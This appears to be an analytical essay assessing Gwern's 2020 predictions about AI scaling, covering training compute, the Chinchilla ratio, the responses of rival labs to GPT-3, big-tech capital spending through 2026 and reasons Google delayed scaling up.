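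The main result, that data and parameters should grow at about the same rate, has held up. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the study, notes that other researchers have also found this, although better data can lower the best ratio of data to parameters.

By this standard GPT-3 was far too large for its data, with only 1.7 tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, its compute would have suited a model with about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. A thousand times GPT-3's compute would suit about 1.6 trillion parameters and 32 trillion tokens, three times as much text as Jones had allowed for.

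Parameter counts stopped being a useful guide to scale. Llama 3.1 405B has fewer parameters than Megatron-Turing NLG but took 44 times as much compute to train. Its compute implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens, or 39 per parameter, well above the Chinchilla ratio. Developers now often deliberately exceed this ratio, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

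People in the thread had also been thinking in terms of parameters. In 2021 Gwern quoted the head of the chipmaker Cerebras, who had gathered from talking to OpenAI that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. Training a model that large would take about 6,000 times GPT-3's compute under the 2020 recipe, and nearly four million times for a dense model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Another participant, who had reported similar expectations among engineers, later supposed that the new scaling laws made "this sort of thinking obsolete".

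### Whether Gwern's reply was right

Gwern was right that scaling would not stall near 10,000 petaflop/s-days. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 240,000 petaflop/s-days for GPT-4 and about 5.8 million for Grok 4. Models kept improving as compute grew.

Gwern's reasons were weaker. Kaplan and colleagues' estimate was indeed vague, but its margin of error ran from 10^3 to 10^5, and Gwern's range left out the lower part. GPT-3 was still on the curve, but this proved little, because it used less compute than the central estimate for the crossing and should have been on the curve either way. Gwern's point about longer passages may have had some merit, but it was unrelated to the mistake that DeepMind later found.

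That mistake probably explains the crossing. If data grow as C^0.5 instead of C^0.26, Kaplan and colleagues' data formula gives an error that falls as C^−0.0475, almost as fast as the C^−0.05 of their compute formula. The two lines become nearly parallel, and the contradiction mostly disappears. This is only a rough check, because the two papers fitted different equations, but it suggests that the predicted wall came from giving large models too little text. The commenter who worried about data came closer to the cause than Gwern did, although the problem in 2020 was that developers used too little text when plenty more was available.

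### Late 2026

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, 14 months after its release. If the record had grown fivefold a year, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then, more than six times Grok 4's compute. Larger runs may exist, because the leading companies rarely disclose their compute. But one of them has said that its runs are smaller than outsiders thought.

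Jared Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That limit is about 320 times GPT-3's compute and a fifth of Grok 4's. Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms.

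The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays Anthropic's clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from rewards. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have taken more than 10^26, which the word "most" allows.

Even so, a model with 320 times GPT-3's compute in 2026 is worth far more than the same compute was in 2020. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, meaning that each year the same result takes a third of the compute. Over six years that compounds to a factor of 729. By this reckoning, 10^26 FLOP in mid-2026 does the work of some 230,000 times GPT-3's compute with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI's range of two- to sixfold a year stretches the answer from 20,000 to 15 million, so the figure is good for little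 more than showing that better methods have probably mattered at least as much as bigger runs. (Gwern had noticed an early case in the thread. On one task, XLNet, a model from 2019 with a different design, matched a version of GPT-3 with more than ten times as many parameters.)

Reinforcement learning has also made prediction error a weaker guide to ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan's post on Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Their errors after the first stage of training were nearly identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower error than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Errors are only loosely comparable between companies, because each measures them on its own text. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports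 that the best score on a separate index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the change came at about the time reasoning models appeared.

For these reasons, the compute of a single training run is a poor measure of progress and a risky basis for regulation. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and another author of the 2020 paper, has said a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June, even though it expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

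Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's total bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The compute used in single training runs could still grow a great deal, but one easy source of that growth, making runs longer, is running out. Frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027, and further growth will then have to come from using more or faster chips at once.

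## What the rival labs did and spent from 2020 to 2024

DeepMind began training a model larger than GPT-3 within four months of Gwern's reply but did not announce it until a year later. Google Brain announced a far larger one in April 2022, and Meta released its own equivalent of GPT-3 a month later. So researchers at the rival labs did act on GPT-3, but the people who controlled the big budgets took longer, and spending rose sharply only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

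### DeepMind

According to *Scaling Language Models*, DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, on 4,096 of Google's TPU chips. That is 38 days, so the run must have started by November 23. DeepMind also had to collect the data and test smaller models first, which suggests it decided to go ahead in the summer or early autumn. At about that time, Gwern wrote that the lab would spend another decade or two copying the brain piece by piece.

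Gopher beat GPT-3 in many areas, though Jack Clark attributed some of the gain to better training data in his newsletter, Import AI (2021). A forum post, *Is the scaling race finally on*, concluded that DeepMind had secretly matched or surpassed GPT-3 within the same year. This is hard to reconcile with Gwern's view that rivals were too set in their ways to respond.

Two of Gwern's other claims still stand. Gopher did not exist in July 2020, so it is not evidence that DeepMind already had a hidden model then. DeepMind also did not bet the company. Training Gopher took 1.8 times GPT-3's compute, and DeepMind's emissions figures imply about 1,150 megawatt-hours of electricity, slightly less than the estimate for GPT-3. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. It had caught up with OpenAI's scale in months and, as far as outsiders know, stayed at that scale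 for more than a year.

DeepMind (2021) announced Gopher on December 8, along with a paper on the ethical and social risks of language models. The one-year delay was twice as long as Gwern's rule of thumb about unpublished work would suggest, so anyone judging DeepMind's beliefs from its publications in 2021 would have got them wrong.

### Google Brain

Google Brain spent 2020 and 2021 mostly on mixture-of-experts models such as GShard and Switch Transformer, and on LaMDA, a model built for conversation. Google showed LaMDA in May 2021 but did not let the public use it. In April 2022, Google announced PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters. Its training run was the largest any developer had announced until GPT-4 came out 11 months later, even though Gwern had called Google Brain too practical for expensive speculation.

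Gwern thought the mixture-of-experts work was a distraction. Leading developers have since adopted the approach, although Gwern says the 2025 versions have almost nothing in common with Switch Transformer.

David Luan ran engineering at OpenAI, then led Google's language model work and co-led Google Brain before founding the startup Adept in 2022. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he recalls waking up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, because he assumed Google would get there first. Google had the chips and the inventors of the transformer. One of them, Noam Shazeer, had been talking about trillion-parameter models since 2017.

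When Luan moved from OpenAI to Google, he learned what had prevented giant training jobs there. Google Brain gave its researchers credits, which they used to buy chip time at prices set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. Luan thinks that if Google had given Shazeer half of its TPUs, "they would have destroyed us".

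At least one senior person at Google Brain, Shazeer, believed in scaling before GPT-3 existed, which contradicts Gwern's account of the researchers. His belief is easier to reconcile with a narrower version of Gwern's claim, that executives who shared Shazeer's conviction could have overruled the credit system but for years didn't.

### Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic

In May 2022, Meta released OPT, a dense model with 175 billion parameters, matching the size of GPT-3 from two years earlier. Llama followed in February 2023, with at most 65 billion parameters but much more training text.

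Meta is the best evidence that a company can scale without believing in the scaling hypothesis. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, kept scoffing at the idea and proposing designs made of separate engineered modules. Gwern wrote in 2022 that the company's researchers seemed to be adopting scaling reluctantly, because they couldn't get publishable results otherwise. By 2024, Meta was one of the few companies that had trained a model, Llama 3.1 405B, with more than 100 times GPT-3's compute.

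Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, after a demonstration of GPT-2 that Luan helped prepare. This matched Jones's $1 billion figure a year before he wrote his essay, although the money went to a whole company rather than a single model. Microsoft invested again in 2021 and announced a third, multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023, which the press put at $10 billion. It also had its own large model, Megatron-Turing NLG.

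Some of OpenAI's strongest believers left to compete with it. Dario Amodei, whom Gwern had named as one of them, founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021, about 25 times what Jones estimated GPT-3's compute cost ($5 million), but not enough to buy the hardware for a model 100 times larger.

### Beyond "the usual suspects"

Gwern's test in 2020 was whether organizations beyond the familiar names would start building large models. By the end of 2022 at least five had announced dense models as large as GPT-3, and a sixth had come fairly close:

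| Organization | Model | Year | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (China) | PanGu-α | 2021 | 200 billion |
| Naver (South Korea) | HyperCLOVA | 2021 | 204 billion |
| AI21 Labs (Israel) | Jurassic-1 Jumbo | 2021 | 178 billion |
| Inspur (China) | Yuan 1.0 | 2021 | 245 billion |
| BigScience (international research group) | BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion |
| Yandex (Russia) | YaLM | 2022 | 100 billion |

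The newcomers had clearly stopped dismissing scaling. When Gopher appeared, Import AI already described the developers of such models as a club that included Huawei and Inspur.

Parameter counts overstate the newcomers' strength, because a large model can be poorly trained. Gwern found the samples from PanGu and other Chinese models generally underwhelming. *Is the scaling race finally on* also reported that training became less stable at around 100 billion parameters and that BigScience's runs kept failing. This gives some support to the commenter who suggested in 2020 that engineering was holding Google back, though it evidently didn't hold DeepMind back for long.

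All six were reproducing what OpenAI had done in 2020, and none came near PaLM's compute. The indicator measured how far belief in GPT-3 had spread, but it provided little evidence of who would pay for a model 100 times larger.

### Gwern's reassessments in 2021 and 2022

In July 2021, a year after the original reply, Gwern still held that no one at the relevant corporations "truly believes in scaling" or wants to commit the resources. Some had imitated GPT-3, but nobody had built anything much bigger. Gwern now also criticized OpenAI for growing complacent as it turned into a software business, and thought Anthropic was starting without much urgency.

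Gwern also explained why progress had stopped there. GPT-3 had used up only one kind of overhang, the money a corporate research group can easily spend on computing. The next step would need a far larger budget, though still only about a tenth of what a company loses on one failed drug. By this account, a research group can copy GPT-3 on its own authority, but only executives can approve a model 100 times larger.

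DeepMind had finished Gopher seven months before Gwern wrote this, so the remark about belief was too harsh, but the remark about size was correct.

In 2022 someone returned to *Are we in an AI overhang?* and asked Gwern for an update. Gwern answered that DeepMind and Google Brain had both "moved enormously towards scaling", DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain somewhat more slowly. Gwern did not find this very surprising, given how many results had followed GPT-3. This answer is hard to reconcile with Gwern's 2020 claim that rivals would not admit their mistake until it was too late.

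Gwern now suspected that constraints from the top of the organization mattered more than disbelief. Both Google labs seemed unable to release products, and their researchers kept leaving for startups where they could release them. This explanation is much closer to Luan's account than to the original reply.

### ChatGPT and the merger at Google

For GPT-3's second anniversary, Gwern wrote *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, with predictions for the next two years. One was that the tech giants would be "too terrified of PR" to give people direct access to their models. He expected them to use the models behind the scenes, for tasks such as ranking search results, while startups produced the striking applications.

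OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. It was the kind of striking application from a startup that Gwern had predicted, but Gwern had also expected the giants to stay behind the scenes. Instead, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, in February 2023, after keeping LaMDA from the public for almost two years. In a later note, Gwern calls the mistake about the giants "the most important wrong prediction" and says that ChatGPT created a "Sputnik moment" which panicked them into removing all their guardrails. The claim about guardrails is exaggerated, since Google and the others still restrict what their chatbots will do. Gwern doesn't regret the mistake, arguing that nobody at OpenAI or elsewhere foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be.

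Google also reorganized its AI labs. Chief executive Sundar Pichai declared a "code red" in December 2022, according to StationLM's notes on the company's AI history. In April 2023 he merged Google Brain and DeepMind under Demis Hassabis and had them concentrate on Gemini, their answer to ChatGPT. According to Gwern, this ended work on Gato, a DeepMind project to train one network for chat, games and robotics. Hassabis, whom Gwern had portrayed as the leading opponent of plain scaling, now ran the lab that probably trained the first model with 100 times GPT-3's compute. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra eight months after the merger.

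### Capital expenditure

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $22.3 billion on capital expenditure in 2020, $24.6 billion in 2021, $31.5 billion in 2022, $32.3 billion in 2023 and $52.5 billion in 2024, according to annual report figures on Stockopedia. Spending barely rose in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, then rose 63% in 2024. Data centers take time to plan and build, so a delay of about a year is unsurprising.

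Combined spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft shows a similar change of pace. Voronoi, a data graphics site, puts the total at $94 billion in 2020. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) gives $406 billion for 2023 and 2024 combined, and its *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* gives $251 billion for 2024, which leaves about $155 billion for 2023. On these figures, spending grew about 18% a year from 2020 to 2023 and 62% in 2024. The comparison isn't exact, because Platformonomics includes equipment acquired through finance leases and Voronoi seems to count less. But a broader count for 2020 would make the early growth slower and the acceleration sharper.

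For 2024, Longterm Wiki lists $83 billion for Amazon, $56 billion for Microsoft, $52.5 billion for Alphabet and $37 billion for Meta. These figures add up to less than Platformonomics' total, probably because they exclude leases. The four companies spent $416 billion in 2025, and in early 2026 Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft alone projected $495 billion for that year, according to S&P Global (2026).

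S&P Global also says that projection is six times the 2020 level, which implies that the three companies spent about $82 billion in 2020. Jones had guessed $60 billion, so his argument that they could afford a billion-dollar model was stronger than he knew. Such a model would have taken little more than 1% of their combined capital budgets.

Not all of this spending was due to a belief in scaling. Amazon's total includes warehouses and trucks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that about half of Google's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business and that, by outside estimates, about half of Meta's was used to recommend posts and ads in mid-2025. Google owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet Epoch AI isn't sure that DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023,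 which is a more direct sign of what ChatGPT changed.

### Single training runs and Jones's $1 billion

Individual models cost far less than these totals. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of the largest training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They estimate that Gemini Ultra cost $30 million in electricity and hardware depreciation, less than a thousandth of Alphabet's capital expenditure in 2023.

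Jones had expected a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 to cost $1 billion or more. Gemini Ultra used about 160 times GPT-3's compute and cost about $30 million. That compute came to about 580,000 petaflop/s-days, at $52 each. GPT-4 cost $40 million, or about $165 per petaflop/s-day. Both rates fall between Jones's lower bound of $25 and his main estimate of $1,000. Newer chips account for part of the saving, and so does the accounting method. Jones charged the chips' whole price to one year of use, while Cottier and colleagues count only depreciation.

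Jones's figure is much more accurate as an estimate of the hardware's price. The hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million. Scaling that up gives about $1.2 billion for a model with 100 times GPT-3's compute, so a company that wanted to build one needed roughly the sum Jones named.

If the trend continues, a single training run will cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei said that developers were already close to that in 2024. OpenAI probably wasn't, because Denain and Wu estimate that all of its final training runs that year cost only about $500 million in total.

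### Why Google held back

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin (2025), in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, told a Stanford audience that the company "for sure messed up". He said Google had underinvested for several years after publishing the transformer paper in 2017 and had not taken the invention seriously enough to scale up the compute. He credited OpenAI with the insight and noted that Ilya Sutskever had left Google to work there. Brin was well placed to know, and his account is close to what Gwern wrote in 2020. But he was explaining a famous missed opportunity in hindsight, after Google had recovered.

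Brin's second reason was that Google was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". Fear of bad publicity explains why LaMDA stayed inside the company, and it fits how quickly Google released Bard once a competitor had taken the risk. It doesn't explain why Google failed to train a larger model in private.

A shortage of chips explains even less in Google's case, because Google had been designing its own for years, and Luan's complaint was about how the company divided them up. The shortage may well have slowed universities and smaller companies. Gwern noted in 2022 that many researchers had never got hold of an A100, Nvidia's data-center chip from 2020, and were still using five-year-old V100s.

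Doubts about profit are harder to dismiss. A chatbot's answer costs more to produce than a page of search results, and in 2022 nobody knew how to earn as much from it. A company with a very profitable search engine had good reason to wait, even if its executives accepted that larger models would be better. ChatGPT then attracted a huge audience, and language models later brought in billions of dollars in revenue.

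*Just pivot to AI*, a LessWrong post, takes Gwern's side, arguing that the scaling hypothesis was public but overlooked until ChatGPT convinced people. But ChatGPT was weak evidence about scaling. Gwern describes it as a somewhat improved version of an existing OpenAI model with a more convenient web interface, and Google had already announced PaLM. In November 2022, Google learned that hundreds of millions of people might want to use such a model, and that a competitor had reached them first. If that was enough to prompt the merger of two labs and the spending of 2024, then doubt about demand had probably held Google's executives back at least as much as doubt about scaling.
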